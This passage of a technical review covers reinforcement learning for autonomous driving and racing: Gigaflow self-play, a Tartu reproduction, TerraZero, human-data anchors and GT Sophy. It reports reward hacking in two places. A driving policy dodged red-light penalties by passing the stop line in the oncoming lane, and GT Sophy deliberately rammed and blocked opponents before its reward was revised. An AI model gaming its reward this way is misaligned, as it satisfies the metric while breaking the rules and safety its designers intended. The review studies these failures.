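The full run took Cusumano-Towner and colleagues less than ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. It simulated 38,400 worlds in parallel for a total of a trillion steps, which amounts to 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years, of driving. At their quoted price of under $5 per million km, the run would cost less than $8,000.

To follow the policy's progress, they used two test scenes in which the same policy drove every car. In one, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into a single lane. In the other, road closures force three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights.

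| Training steps | Distance driven | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | – | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | – | They drive forward, avoid collisions and sometimes change lanes, but can't merge across several lanes |
| 5 billion | – | They begin to merge, but usually fail from the farthest lane |
| 10 billion | 3 million km | They sometimes merge from the farthest lane |
| 100 billion | 90 million km | They all get through the motorway bottleneck reliably |
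| 1 trillion | 1,600 million km | They also get through the road closures reliably, with left turns across traffic and U-turns |

The cars therefore learned basic driving in about a thousandth of the run and spent most of the rest learning to negotiate with other cars. By the end, a car could find another route when an obstruction blocked the road 156 metres ahead, although the system has no separate route planner. It could also choose between making a three-point turn and driving round the block, depending on the traffic. The two merging scenes don't show how well these skills work among other kinds of driver, because every car in them was controlled by a copy of the same policy.

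### The same recipe in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues followed Gigaflow's approach because they want to put a self-driving car on the streets of Tartu, in Estonia. They trained simulated drivers in the PufferDrive simulator on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. The drivers had random reward weights, as in Gigaflow, and shared the roads with parked cars and with pedestrians that followed fixed paths.

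The attempt to reproduce Gigaflow used two networks, each trained for 8 to 10 days on a single GPU. One was a Transformer, which can relate every object in the scene to every other, and the other was Deep Sets, a simpler design similar to Gigaflow's. Each had about 600,000 weights, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's policy and critic together. The Transformer is slower to run, so it completed only 57 years of simulated driving, while Deep Sets completed 630. Gigaflow had driven for more than 57 years by 10 billion steps, when its cars still couldn't merge reliably.

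Training also had to vary how strongly each car responded to its steering and throttle, by up to 10% above or below normal. The network's inputs didn't include the size of this variation. Without the variation, the cars oversteered or understeered in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

The table gives CARLA driving scores on three sets of routes, with the percentage of the route completed in brackets.

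| Routes | Tartu Transformer | Tartu Deep Sets | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | 29 (84%) | 30 (56%) | 93 (97%) |
| LAV | 17 (80%) | 27 (52%) | 99 (99%) |
| Longest6 | 23 (67%) | 18 (36%) | 92 (99%) |

The comparison favours Gigaflow, which trained on variants of CARLA's own maps, while the Tartu networks had never driven on them. The Tartu networks were also smaller and had less experience, so their low scores don't show that Gigaflow's method fails. But experience alone doesn't explain the results, since Deep Sets drove 11 times as long as the Transformer and completed less of every route set.

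### Where the points went

The Transformer collided about as rarely as Gigaflow. Across all its CARLA runs, it had 15 collisions with other vehicles, some of which the other driver caused, and one with a pedestrian. It lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules and failing to finish routes.

Red-light violations were the policy's most frequent infraction on all three route sets. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of them and estimated that 84% occurred because training and CARLA defined a violation differently. In training, a car lost points if any part of it was over the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it is fully inside the junction. Training never penalised this, so the policy had no incentive to avoid it.

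The other 16% were reward hacking. The stop lines covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car avoided the penalty for running a red light by driving round the line in the oncoming lane.

The stop-sign violations had a different cause. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in the city, so the researchers treated every such line as a yield line and set no penalty for crossing it. They couldn't tell for certain what Gigaflow had done, because its paper makes conflicting statements about stop lines. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched in CARLA, there was no other vehicle the car needed to deal with. In 24% the car stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14% it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

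Failures to finish were mostly navigation errors. The car left its route in 45% of the test runs, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint, and it got stuck in 17%. Sometimes it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both then braked and stayed still. In self-play the oncoming car might have made room, but CARLA's rule-based car did not. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other drivers to cooperate as one likely reason for their lower scores.

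### Which traffic rules emerge without a reward

Sisask and colleagues built test scenes on the Tartu map and judged the driving by eye to see which rules the Transformer had learned.

In 128 turns, the car started in the wrong lane. It changed to the correct lane in all but one. Before right turns it usually moved over early and gradually, but before left turns it waited until the last 1 to 3 seconds.

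In each of 63 scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. The two would have collided if they had kept a constant speed, but there were no collisions. The car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, although it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the network, the outcome changed in only one scene. The cars had learned to settle which one goes first, but there is no evidence that they used the stop line to do it.

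At crosswalks, the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped in 14% of cases, drove across in front of them in 15%, and let them go first and passed behind them in the other 71%. The reward included nothing about giving way to pedestrians, so it is perhaps surprising that the car did so this often, but a real car would need to be far more consistent.

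This pattern makes sense in self-play. Using the correct lane for a turn helps a car avoid crossing another's path, regardless of the law. Priority at a junction is a convention, and a group of identical drivers can avoid collisions by following a different convention. The policy had never encountered drivers in Tartu, who expect the side road to give way.

### How to find faults of this kind

Both teams learned more by watching failures on video and sorting them by cause, since a designer can't tell from a driving score of 29 what to fix.

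Some apparent driving errors are faults in the software. Late in training, Gigaflow's cars crashed so rarely that extremely rare bugs caused most of the remaining incidents. For example, many off-road events happened at gaps in the map, some less than a millimetre wide, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues now treat any point within 15 cm of the road as on the road. They repeatedly trained a policy, watched its failures and fixed the bugs they found. To speed this up, they made a simplified simulator with a single car, in which a complete training run took less than 20 minutes. They also built tools to reproduce the exact steps that led to each failure.

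The test itself can also cause failures. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures in the Waymax simulator and found that in 20% of them a vehicle had appeared in front of the car or inside it. Deciding what caused a failure requires judgement, and designers have an interest in blaming the simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed only five of Gigaflow's 187 Waymax collisions to avoidable mistakes by their policy, and they published videos of the failures so that others could check.

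Once the simulator and the test are ruled out as causes of an unwanted behaviour, the designer can compare the return with and without it. Suppose a car is at a light that will stay red for 10 more seconds, and the rewards beyond the light are worth 0.5 discounted points. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, waiting reduces their value to 0.18 points. Under the weights that Sisask and colleagues used for testing, the car loses 1 point for crossing a red line and 0.025 points per step for driving against the traffic, or 0.25 points for a one-second detour. The last column adds a 1-point penalty for entering the junction on red by any route, similar to a remedy they propose.

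| Choice | Return | Return with the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for green | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Drive over the stop line | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Go round it in the oncoming lane | 0.25 | −0.75 |

Going round the line has the highest return, so further training would strengthen the habit. Half of the drivers in training also had a lane-direction weight at least ten times smaller, so they lost almost no reward by taking the detour. With the added penalty, waiting becomes the best choice.

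This ranking depends on the discount factor. With Gigaflow's settings, waiting 10 seconds reduces the value of the rewards beyond the light by only about 3%, and waiting ranks first even without the added penalty. This may partly explain why Gigaflow ran so few red lights, which puzzled Sisask and colleagues because its penalty was very similar to theirs.

If the unwanted behaviour earns a lower return than the desired one, the reward is probably not the cause. A Tartu car that stops halfway round a tight bend misses the reward for all the remaining waypoints, so it would earn more by finishing the turn. Sisask and colleagues suspect that it had never encountered such bends in training. Training on more varied roads would address that, whereas the green-light habit in Roach and the detour round the stop line required a different reward.

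Hiding an input, as they did with the stop lines, is another useful check. If the behaviour stays the same, the policy wasn't using that information, so making the stop line clearer on the map wouldn't help.

### What TerraZero changes

TerraZero, from the company Applied Intuition, keeps Gigaflow's random weights but changes much of the rest. Wu and colleagues take their road maps from real cities as well as from CARLA. They also add road users controlled by hand-written rules, such as IDM cars with different driving styles, jaywalking pedestrians, construction workers and vehicles that have already crashed. These road users may not behave as the policy would, so the policy depends less on copies of itself.

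TerraZero sets fixed penalties for breaking traffic rules. Running a red light loses 3 points plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed, and failing to stop properly at a stop sign loses 5, while reaching the goal earns 1. To satisfy a stop sign, the car has to stay below a set speed for a certain time. Every driver therefore has a strong reason to stop at a red light, whereas a few drivers in Gigaflow lose almost nothing by running one. The red-light check still depends on whether the car's path crosses the stop line, so a large penalty alone wouldn't rule out driving round the line.

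TerraZero also replaces advantage filtering with a method that samples short stretches of driving, favouring those with large advantages but excluding none. A stretch with ten times the total advantage of another is about seven times as likely to enter an update. The program also hides the goal from 30% of the vehicles, so they have to drive sensibly by following the road.

On nuPlan's standard test scenes, TerraZero scores 94.2, nearly the same as Gigaflow's 93.8. Its gain is clearer on InterPlan, a set of 80 rare situations such as accident sites and lanes blocked by construction, where it scores 70.9 and the best earlier planner scored 63.7. Wu and colleagues note that TerraZero's training contained similar situations. The result therefore supports practising rare events in simulation, but it is weaker evidence about events that nobody thought to include. On a larger version of the test,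 progress along the route was the weakest part of the score, and collisions were rare.

The policy also seems to follow the lane layout instead of keeping to a memorised side of the road. A version trained only in American cities drove on the left in Singapore. Its realism score there was 0.747, compared with 0.748 for a version whose training included Singapore.

In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the TerraZero simulator to train cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with its own rewards and movement model. Pedestrians lose points for walking in the road away from a crosswalk, for example, and a car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian. The system's realism score was 0.631, and it fell to 0.604 when all three types shared the same rewards and movement model. On the same test, Gigaflow scored 0.619 with a scripted controller for its pedestrians, and TerraZero's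 own version for all three types scored 0.632. These results show that separate rewards and movement models help, but not that the system is more realistic than TerraZero.

None of these systems learns from human driving, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

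## Using human driving data so that the agent fits in with people

A policy can reach its goals without crashing and still be unfit to share a road with people, because good driving depends partly on convention. Imagine two cars that meet on a narrow road. Each can steer to its own right or its own left. If they make the same choice they pass safely and earn 1 point each, and otherwise they collide and lose 1 point each. When a share p of drivers keep right, keeping right earns on average

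p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

and keeping left earns 1 − 2p. Suppose that early in self-play 51% of the copies happen to keep right. Keeping right then earns 0.02 points and keeping left loses 0.02, so training makes keeping right more common until every car does it. If 51% had kept left, every car would have ended up on the left, with the same return.

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) points out that copies of the same agent may also drive much closer together than people would find comfortable, because each car can rely on the others to react as it would.

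On a real map, a simulated car that starts where a recorded driver started and heads for the place that driver reached has little to gain from driving on the wrong side of the road. The map and recorded positions don't determine speed, following distance or which car goes first. Designers can specify these with many reward terms, as in Gigaflow, or base them on recordings of human driving.

### Imitation with a safety reward

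In early combinations of the two methods, most of the learning came from human data. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. The policy maximised

E[Σ γᵗR] + λ × E[log π(a | s)]

The first part is the expected discounted return. The second, the imitation part, is an average over the recordings, and it rises as the policy π gives a higher probability to what the human driver did. The reward R covers only safety. A car loses points when it is within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, so at a gap of 0.4 metres it loses 0.6 points per step. R does not reward progress, because the imitation part already trains the car to move.

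On the most dangerous test segments, the policy trained with both imitation and a reward collided or left the road 38% less often than one trained by imitation alone. It also failed less often than a policy trained only on the reward, which swerved and accelerated abruptly. The reward helped most where recordings were scarce. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the hardest 1% of segments, the imitation-only policy became much worse, but the combined policy did not. However, all other road users followed their recorded movements, so the policy was never trained in traffic that reacted to it.

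### A penalty for driving unlike people

Later researchers reversed the balance. Their policies learn mostly from self-play, and a small amount of human data steers them towards human habits. In the first stage, a network τ learns to copy recorded actions by minimising

−Σ log τ(a | o)

where o is what the driver could observe and a is what the driver did. The researchers then freeze this network and use it as an *anchor*. In the second stage, a new policy π learns from scratch by self-play, with an extra term in the loss that training minimises:

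loss = L_PPO + λ × average of D(τ ‖ π)

D(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a | o) × log[τ(a | o) ÷ π(a | o)]

L_PPO is PPO's usual loss, and D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a sum over all possible actions. D is zero when each action has the same probability under both networks, and it grows as π gives less probability to actions that are likely under τ.

On the narrow road, suppose the anchor keeps right with a probability of 0.9. A policy that does the same incurs no penalty. For a policy that keeps right with a probability of only 0.1, D is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9) = 1.76. With λ = 0.075, that adds 0.13 to the loss. Both conventions earn the same reward, so even this small penalty is enough to decide between them. Where one action is clearly safer, the reward can outweigh the penalty for departing from a poor anchor.

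The penalty is averaged over the situations that cars get into during self-play, whereas Lu and colleagues' imitation term covers only recorded situations. The penalty therefore still applies when a car is in a position that no recorded driver was in, although the anchor is less reliable there.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky called this method human-regularised PPO, or HR-PPO, and tried it with 30 minutes of driving from 200 Waymo scenes. In 10,000 unseen scenes, the share of cars that collided with replayed human drivers fell from 27.3% to 14.7%, which is still very high. In *Building Digital Twins via GPU-Accelerated Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a report funded by the US Department of Transportation, they identify simulator speed as the bottleneck. Training had stopped after five days, at 140 million steps.

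### Thirty minutes of data and 20 billion steps

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the experiment in PufferDrive with about 140 times as much practice. Training runs for 20 billion steps, which amount to 63 years of driving and take 15 hours on one consumer GPU. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Each anchor copies 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of human driving. All of this data comes from the Waymo vehicle, with an expert driver at the wheel, because the recorded positions of other vehicles are noisier.

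The imitation baseline is SMART, a model that predicts each vehicle's next short movement much as a language model predicts the next word. Its strongest version was trained on all 52 days of Waymo's training recordings, then trained further in simulation.

In the main test, the policy drives one car in each of 10,000 unseen scenes, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. An *at-fault collision* is one in which the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it. The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which the policy drives every car.

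| Training | Human driving copied | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road events | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Using 30 minutes of human driving data cut the agent's at-fault collisions to a third. The resulting rate was well below that of SMART, which had at-fault collisions in 12.5% of scenes with the same data.

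However, collisions that were not the car's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, perhaps because the new policy drives more slowly and so spends longer among cars that can't avoid it. Off-road events more than doubled. The share of scenes that the car completed without mishap therefore barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%, though it reached 97.6% with 30 hours of data. HR-PPO had also left the road more often than plain self-play when the other drivers were replayed from recordings. The recordings may be partly responsible, since the car left the road in 1.2% of scenes when Cornelisse and colleagues rounded the recorded actions to the simulator's fixed set and replayed them.

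The policy didn't get its skill from the anchor. On its own, the 30-minute anchor completed only 37% of scenes without a mishap.

The 30-minute figure also leaves out some human data. The cars' starting positions and goals in self-play come from up to 50,000 recorded clips, or 125 hours of traffic. With the same anchor but only 10 clips, the at-fault rate was 14%. Clips used this way are much easier to obtain than demonstrations, but the result depends on having many of them.

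### Slower driving and milder collisions

Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by the change in velocity that a collision causes, which is a strong predictor of injury. By their formula, a car that runs straight into another of equal weight changes speed by 0.55 times the closing speed. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when the change exceeds 15 mph (about 24 km/h), which in such a crash means a closing speed of about 44 km/h.

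Without human data, the policy caused 213 at-fault collisions in the 10,000 scenes, and 23% of them exceeded that threshold. With an anchor, it caused 62, and 2% of them exceeded it. The number of dangerous crashes therefore fell from about 50 to about one, and the largest change in velocity fell from 14.8 m/s to 7.4 m/s.

Lower speed probably explains much of this. Plain self-play took an average of 38 steps to finish an episode, and the anchored policy took 64. A recorded driver typically takes the whole clip, which is close to 90 steps. Discounting encourages faster driving, because with γ = 0.99 the point for reaching the goal is worth 0.68 after 38 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.40 after 90.

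The anchored policy still hurries, but much less. Its average distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver, measured along the route, fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. In the researchers' videos, it also leaves longer gaps, avoids cutting in and gives way at junctions.

### How the realism score works

The usual realism score comes from a public competition run by Waymo. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, define realistic agents as those whose behaviour matches the distribution of real driving. A model receives the first 1.1 seconds of a recorded clip and simulates the next 8 seconds 32 times. For each road user, the scoring program then compares nine quantities with the recording:

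- speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions
- distance to the road edge, and road departures

For each quantity, the program makes a histogram of the simulated values and looks up how common the recorded value is. If the recorded car is moving at 10 m/s and a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in the same bar of the histogram, that moment scores 0.25. The program averages the logarithms of the scores over time, so if the next moment scores 0.04, the two average to 0.1. The final score is a weighted average over the nine quantities, with double weight for collisions and road departures.

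The program doesn't require a simulated car to brake at the same instant as the recorded one, so even an exact copy of the recording scores less than 1. In the 2023 edition, an exact copy scored 0.722 and, according to a comparison by Wu and colleagues, agents that never moved scored 0.501, so the useful range of scores is narrow.

Scores from different editions aren't comparable. The team that won in 2023 reported a score of 0.517 in *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), but its entries scored about 0.64 after Waymo revised the scoring. The 2024 edition weights motion at 20%, interaction at 45% and the map at 35%.

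In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, plain self-play scored 0.680, self-play with 30 minutes of human data 0.725, and SMART 0.755. They don't name the edition they used, but it must be later than 2023 because the two higher scores exceed that year's ceiling. Gigaflow's score of 0.619 is from the 2023 edition, so it can't show whether Gigaflow drives more or less like people than these policies. Scores differ widely between editions. The same TerraZero policy scores 0.632 in the 2023 edition and 0.740 for vehicles in the 2024 one.

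SMART was the most human-like model in that study, but it had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the policy with the 30-minute anchor. Copies of SMART also often hit one another.

The score can also penalise good driving. *SPACeR* describes a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a parking lot. The simulated car drove straight on and stayed on the road, but received a low map score because it hadn't turned. Agents also score higher if they repeat collisions that appear in the recordings only because of sensor noise.

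Unnatural motion, on the other hand, lowers the total score only slightly. Plain self-play scored 0.22 for motion, and raising that to 0.49, the level of a leading imitation model, would add just 0.05 to the total under the 2024 weights. The score also covers only selected road users in each scene, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) supplements it with rates of abnormal events among all moving road users.

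### A large model as the anchor

*SPACeR* uses a fine-tuned version of SMART as its anchor. This reference model sees the whole scene, while the policy sees only the area within 50 metres of its own car. At each step the car receives

r = r_task + α × log π_ref(a | s)

so it earns more for actions that are likely under the reference model, π_ref. The training program also subtracts β × D(π ‖ π_ref) from the PPO objective.

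*SPACeR* puts the policy first in the divergence, whereas HR-PPO puts the human model first, and the order changes what the penalty discourages. Suppose the human data show drivers braking 99.9% of the time in some situation and swerving 0.1% of the time, while the policy swerves 20% of the time. The divergence is 0.22 with the human model first and 0.88 with the policy first. *SPACeR* therefore penalizes the policy more heavily for taking actions that people rarely take, while HR-PPO penalizes it more heavily for rarely taking actions that people often take.

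After a billion steps, the policy's realism score was 0.741 in the 2024 edition, compared with 0.710 for self-play without an anchor, 0.716 for HR-PPO and 0.766 for the reference model. The policy collided less often than the reference model, has about a fiftieth as many parameters and simulates about nine times as many scenes per second.

Nearly all of the gain came from the divergence penalty. In a separate comparison, adding only the likelihood reward gave 0.69, slightly less than the task reward alone. The likelihood reward pushes every car towards the single most likely action, but people vary in what they do. With the divergence penalty in place, the reward for reaching the goal was no longer needed.

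The anchor may not need to be large. In *SPACeR*, an anchor a tenth of the size, with a realism score of only 0.64, still produced a policy that scored 0.73. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of their anchor limits their realism score to 0.725, since more human data didn't raise the score. The *SPACeR* result suggests that a better anchor would help only a little.

TerraZero reached this level without human data, scoring 0.740 for vehicles on the same test, though it used 32 data-centre GPUs to *SPACeR*'s one. *SPACeR* scored higher for pedestrians and cyclists, with 0.729 to TerraZero's 0.688, perhaps because it is harder to write a reward for walking and cycling than for driving.

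### Moving to a city without local recordings

Driving conventions differ between cities, and recording human drivers in each new one is slow and expensive. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) introduces NOMAD, a method that needs only a lane map and rough facts about the new city, such as speed limits and traffic density. The main test moves a policy from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left.

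The policy first learns to imitate recordings of Boston drivers. It then continues to learn by self-play for a billion steps on the Singapore map, where a program generates the starting positions and goals. A frozen copy of the Boston policy serves as the anchor, with λ = 0.08. The reward covers only goals, collisions and off-road events.

| Policy tested in Singapore | Goals reached | Realism score |
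|---|---|---|
| Cloned from Boston drivers | 42% | 0.680 |
| Cloned from Singapore drivers (3,200 scenes) | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded drivers' actions, rounded to the simulator's set | 88% | 0.806 |

The ranges cover policies saved at different points in training. Those that reach more goals are slightly less realistic.

A car trained with a Boston anchor still learns to keep left in Singapore, because driving on the right there leads to collisions and missed goals, which outweigh the small penalty for diverging from the anchor. It can keep habits that work in both cities, such as accelerating smoothly, without losing reward. Wang and colleagues also show a move from Singapore to Boston. A policy cloned from Singapore drivers kept left in Boston, and one of its cars hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. After self-play on the Boston map, all four cars in the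 scene kept right and reached their goals.

The largest gain came from learning the new roads, which cut the share of trips that failed with the car off the road from 36% to 0.9%. Self-play in Boston alone improved driving in Singapore much less. Agents trained by self-play in Singapore without an anchor reached nearly every goal but drove less realistically. Adding local recordings to both stages of training gave only a modest further improvement.

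The policy drove every car in these tests, so the success rate doesn't show that it could cope with Singapore's drivers. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a map contains little information about local driving culture.

### Replayed drivers and difficult scenes

The collision rates in the Waymo scenes were measured in replayed traffic, which can't react. Montali and colleagues note that this makes replayed drivers seem far more aggressive than real ones. The at-fault rule excludes many unavoidable collisions, but it also excludes collisions that a car causes by braking for no reason in front of someone.

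An agent can also adapt to the recordings it trains with. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents directly against replayed drivers, and these agents had at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes, a lower rate than any of the self-play policies. When they drove among copies of themselves, their rate was 0.8–1.2%, which was worse than that of the anchored self-play policies. A low collision rate with replayed drivers is therefore weak evidence that an agent would drive well among people who respond to it.

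Results also worsen when drivers have to negotiate. Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed those of other road users most often. The at-fault rate in these scenes was 4.9% without human data and 2.6% with the 30-minute anchor. SMART had a rate of 2.7% and slightly fewer collisions overall, although Cornelisse and colleagues write that their policies keep the same lead over the baselines in these scenes. SMART completed fewer scenes without a mishap, 43% against 93%. In IDM traffic, the anchor lowered the at-fault rate from 3.8% to 2.8% but left the share of successful trips at 89%.

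One likely cause is that nine-second clips contain few close encounters, so the policy gets little training on them. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest training more often on scenes the policy handles poorly and adding drivers who can't see other cars, as Gigaflow does. They also suggest letting the anchor drive some of the other cars, so that the policy trains with partners that behave more like people.

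## Racing games, where agents have beaten the best human drivers

The clearest wins for reinforcement learning over human drivers come from racing games, because a person and an agent can drive the same car on the same track and be timed the same way. The human opponents are known drivers who have won titles, so their skill is well established. Road driving is harder to compare, because human crash rates depend on the roads, the drivers and which crashes people report. Nearly all of the clearest wins come from Gran Turismo, and most of the researchers work for Sony, which owns the game.

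### Racing against the clock

Lap time makes a poor reward because the agent receives it only once a lap, and it doesn't show which corner the agent took badly. Fuchs and colleagues instead rewarded each metre of progress along the track's centre line. With that reward alone, the car scraped along the wall in sharp bends instead of braking. A small fixed penalty for touching the wall made no difference, and a large one made the car brake to a halt and stay there. The penalty worked when it was proportional to the square of the car's speed.

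In the setting the researchers examined most closely, the agent beat the fastest human time after 56 to 73 hours of training, or about 950,000 km of driving. Starting from a policy cloned from human drivers didn't improve the final result. The agent's lap times varied by only about 0.015 seconds, compared with 0.48 seconds for an invited driver from the top 1% of players.

The next agent, GT Sophy, raced against other cars as well as in time trials. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained it with a version of soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Fuchs and colleagues had used. Unlike PPO, soft actor-critic keeps past steps in a large buffer and trains on them repeatedly. This matters because Gran Turismo runs only in real time, so new steps are slow to collect. GT Sophy's critic predicts a range of possible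 returns instead of a single average, and without this change the agent would not have beaten the best human on the Lago Maggiore track.

GT Sophy was faster than 95% of players after a day or two of training. It trained for at least nine more days to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap times. In July 2021, three leading players tried to beat its times while watching a "ghost" of its car on the track.

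| Track and car | Agent's lap (seconds) | Best human lap (seconds) | Human opponent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First track, Audi TT Cup | 75.913 | 76.062 | Fastest of 52,303 players | Fuchs and colleagues |
| First track, Mazda Demio | 99.408 | 99.445 | Fastest of 28,083 players | Fuchs and colleagues |
| Second track, Audi TT Cup | 126.701 | 127.319 | Fastest of 52,335 players | Fuchs and colleagues |
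| Dragon Trail Seaside | 106.417 | 107.964 | Emily Jones | Wurman and colleagues |
| Lago Maggiore | 114.249 | 114.466 | Valerio Gallo | Wurman and colleagues |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | 193.080 | 194.888 | Igor Fraga | Wurman and colleagues |

After studying GT Sophy's line at Maggiore, Gallo improved his lap time to 114.181 seconds, faster than the agent's lap at the event.

### GT Sophy's reward

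A reward for progress, combined with a few penalties, is enough to train a car to drive alone on the track. Among other cars, an agent trained with this reward learned to follow a fast opponent, which earned plenty of reward with little risk of a collision. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a reward for passing. Against a slightly weaker version of itself, a team of four GT Sophy cars scored about 20 points out of 39 with the passing reward and about 15 without it.

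The table shows a later form of the reward, with weights from *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025).

| Term | How it is measured | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line | 1 |
| Off course | Penalty for time with three or more tyres out of bounds, multiplied by speed | 10 |
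| Wall contact | Penalty for time touching a barrier, multiplied by speed | 20 |
| Any collision | Fixed penalty for touching another car | 6 |
| Collision speed | Penalty for the square of the speed difference between the cars | 0.5 |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, or lost to it | 3 |
| Steering change | Penalty for the change in steering angle | 0.5 |
| Steering history | Penalty for turning the wheel one way and then quickly back | 5 |

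The 2021 version of GT Sophy replaced the two steering terms with a penalty for slipping tyres. It applied the collision-speed penalty only when the agent ran into a car in front, as a rough measure of fault. Its wall penalty grew with the square of speed. So did its off-course penalty on two of the three tracks, because cutting a corner at high speed can gain a lot of ground. Leaving out the off-course penalty reduced the share of legal laps from 98% to 90% and made the laps slower.

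The passing term counts opponents from 20 metres behind the agent to 40 metres ahead. The agent loses as much by dropping back as it gains by passing, much as in potential-based shaping, so it can't collect points by repeatedly passing the same car.

### Why etiquette is hard to write as a number

Cars may touch in a race, but drivers must not gain an advantage from the contact. Human stewards review each incident and decide who deserves a penalty, partly by considering how the contact affected the cars involved. The rules are ambiguous, and the game signals to the agent only that two cars touched.

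Wurman and colleagues tried to write formulas that assigned blame for collisions. As the formulas became more detailed, the trained agents drove in a way that stewards and test drivers judged much too aggressive. A plausible reason is that the agents weren't penalised for contact that the formula blamed on the other driver. For the final races, the researchers penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added extra penalties for the kinds that stewards would probably punish.

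The larger the penalty for contact, the more cautiously the agent drives. With the weights in the table, a car that goes from 40 metres behind an opponent to 20 metres ahead gains 60 metres, which adds 180 points to its reward before discounting. A light touch lasting one step subtracts about 6. The pass is worthwhile even if a touch is certain, as long as the touch doesn't slow the car or knock it off the track. If the fixed penalty were 600 points, an attempt would be worthwhile only when the risk of contact was below 180/600, or 30%. An agent trained with that penalty would hang back in a crowded first corner, where almost every move is risky.

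This happened at Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks. Raising the penalty for all collisions made the agent very timid, so Wurman and colleagues instead added a penalty for "unsporting" contact, such as hitting another car from behind or from the side on a straight.

The choice of training opponents also affected how aggressively the agent drove. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, while those that trained against an aggressive opponent were no longer competitive. Copies of the agent were poor opponents too, because people sometimes brake a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent that hasn't learned to allow for this hits the human's car from behind and gets the penalty, even though the human's imprecision led to the collision. The final training mixed earlier agents with built-in drivers and included specially arranged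 situations, such as passing a car on a long straight.

A week before the first team event, GT Sophy was ramming opponents on purpose and blocking them, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). The game developer's testers warned that it would be disqualified, and the Sony AI team changed the reward and trained new agents within the week. No formula had captured racing etiquette, so a committee then chose which version would race, using collision counts, videos and the opinions of test drivers.

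### Two team races against champions

In July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced four leading Japanese players, including Takuma Miyazono, winner of the 2020 Nations Cup. First place earned 10 points and last place 1, with double points in the third race, at Sarthe. GT Sophy won the first two races and led 40–38. At Sarthe the humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh, and won the event 86–70. GT Sophy lost despite setting the best lap time in all three races, according to Gran Turismo's official timeline.

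The team had 111 days before the rematch. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes three faults that engineers found in the recordings:

- One car spun off because it switched in mid-corner from a fast policy for an empty track to a cautious one for traffic. A single, deeper network replaced both.
- Cars slowed down when an opponent was 40 to 80 metres ahead, a situation that was rare in training. They relied too much on an input that showed only whether any car was within 75 metres. The engineers removed it and added practice at catching up.
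- One car braked and let a human pass on the last lap. Its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once they fell behind, so the engineers trained better ones.

They also added tests for hesitation and unnecessary braking and used them to reject weak policies. In October GT Sophy took the first two places in every race and won 104–52.

The result shows that GT Sophy could beat these drivers on these tracks after its designers had seen how it lost there. At Sarthe it used a separate policy for the first 2.1 km because the crowded start had proved difficult, although a friendly rematch without the switch had a similar result. Stewards penalised GT Sophy twice for contact in that race and the humans once, and gave two further warnings.

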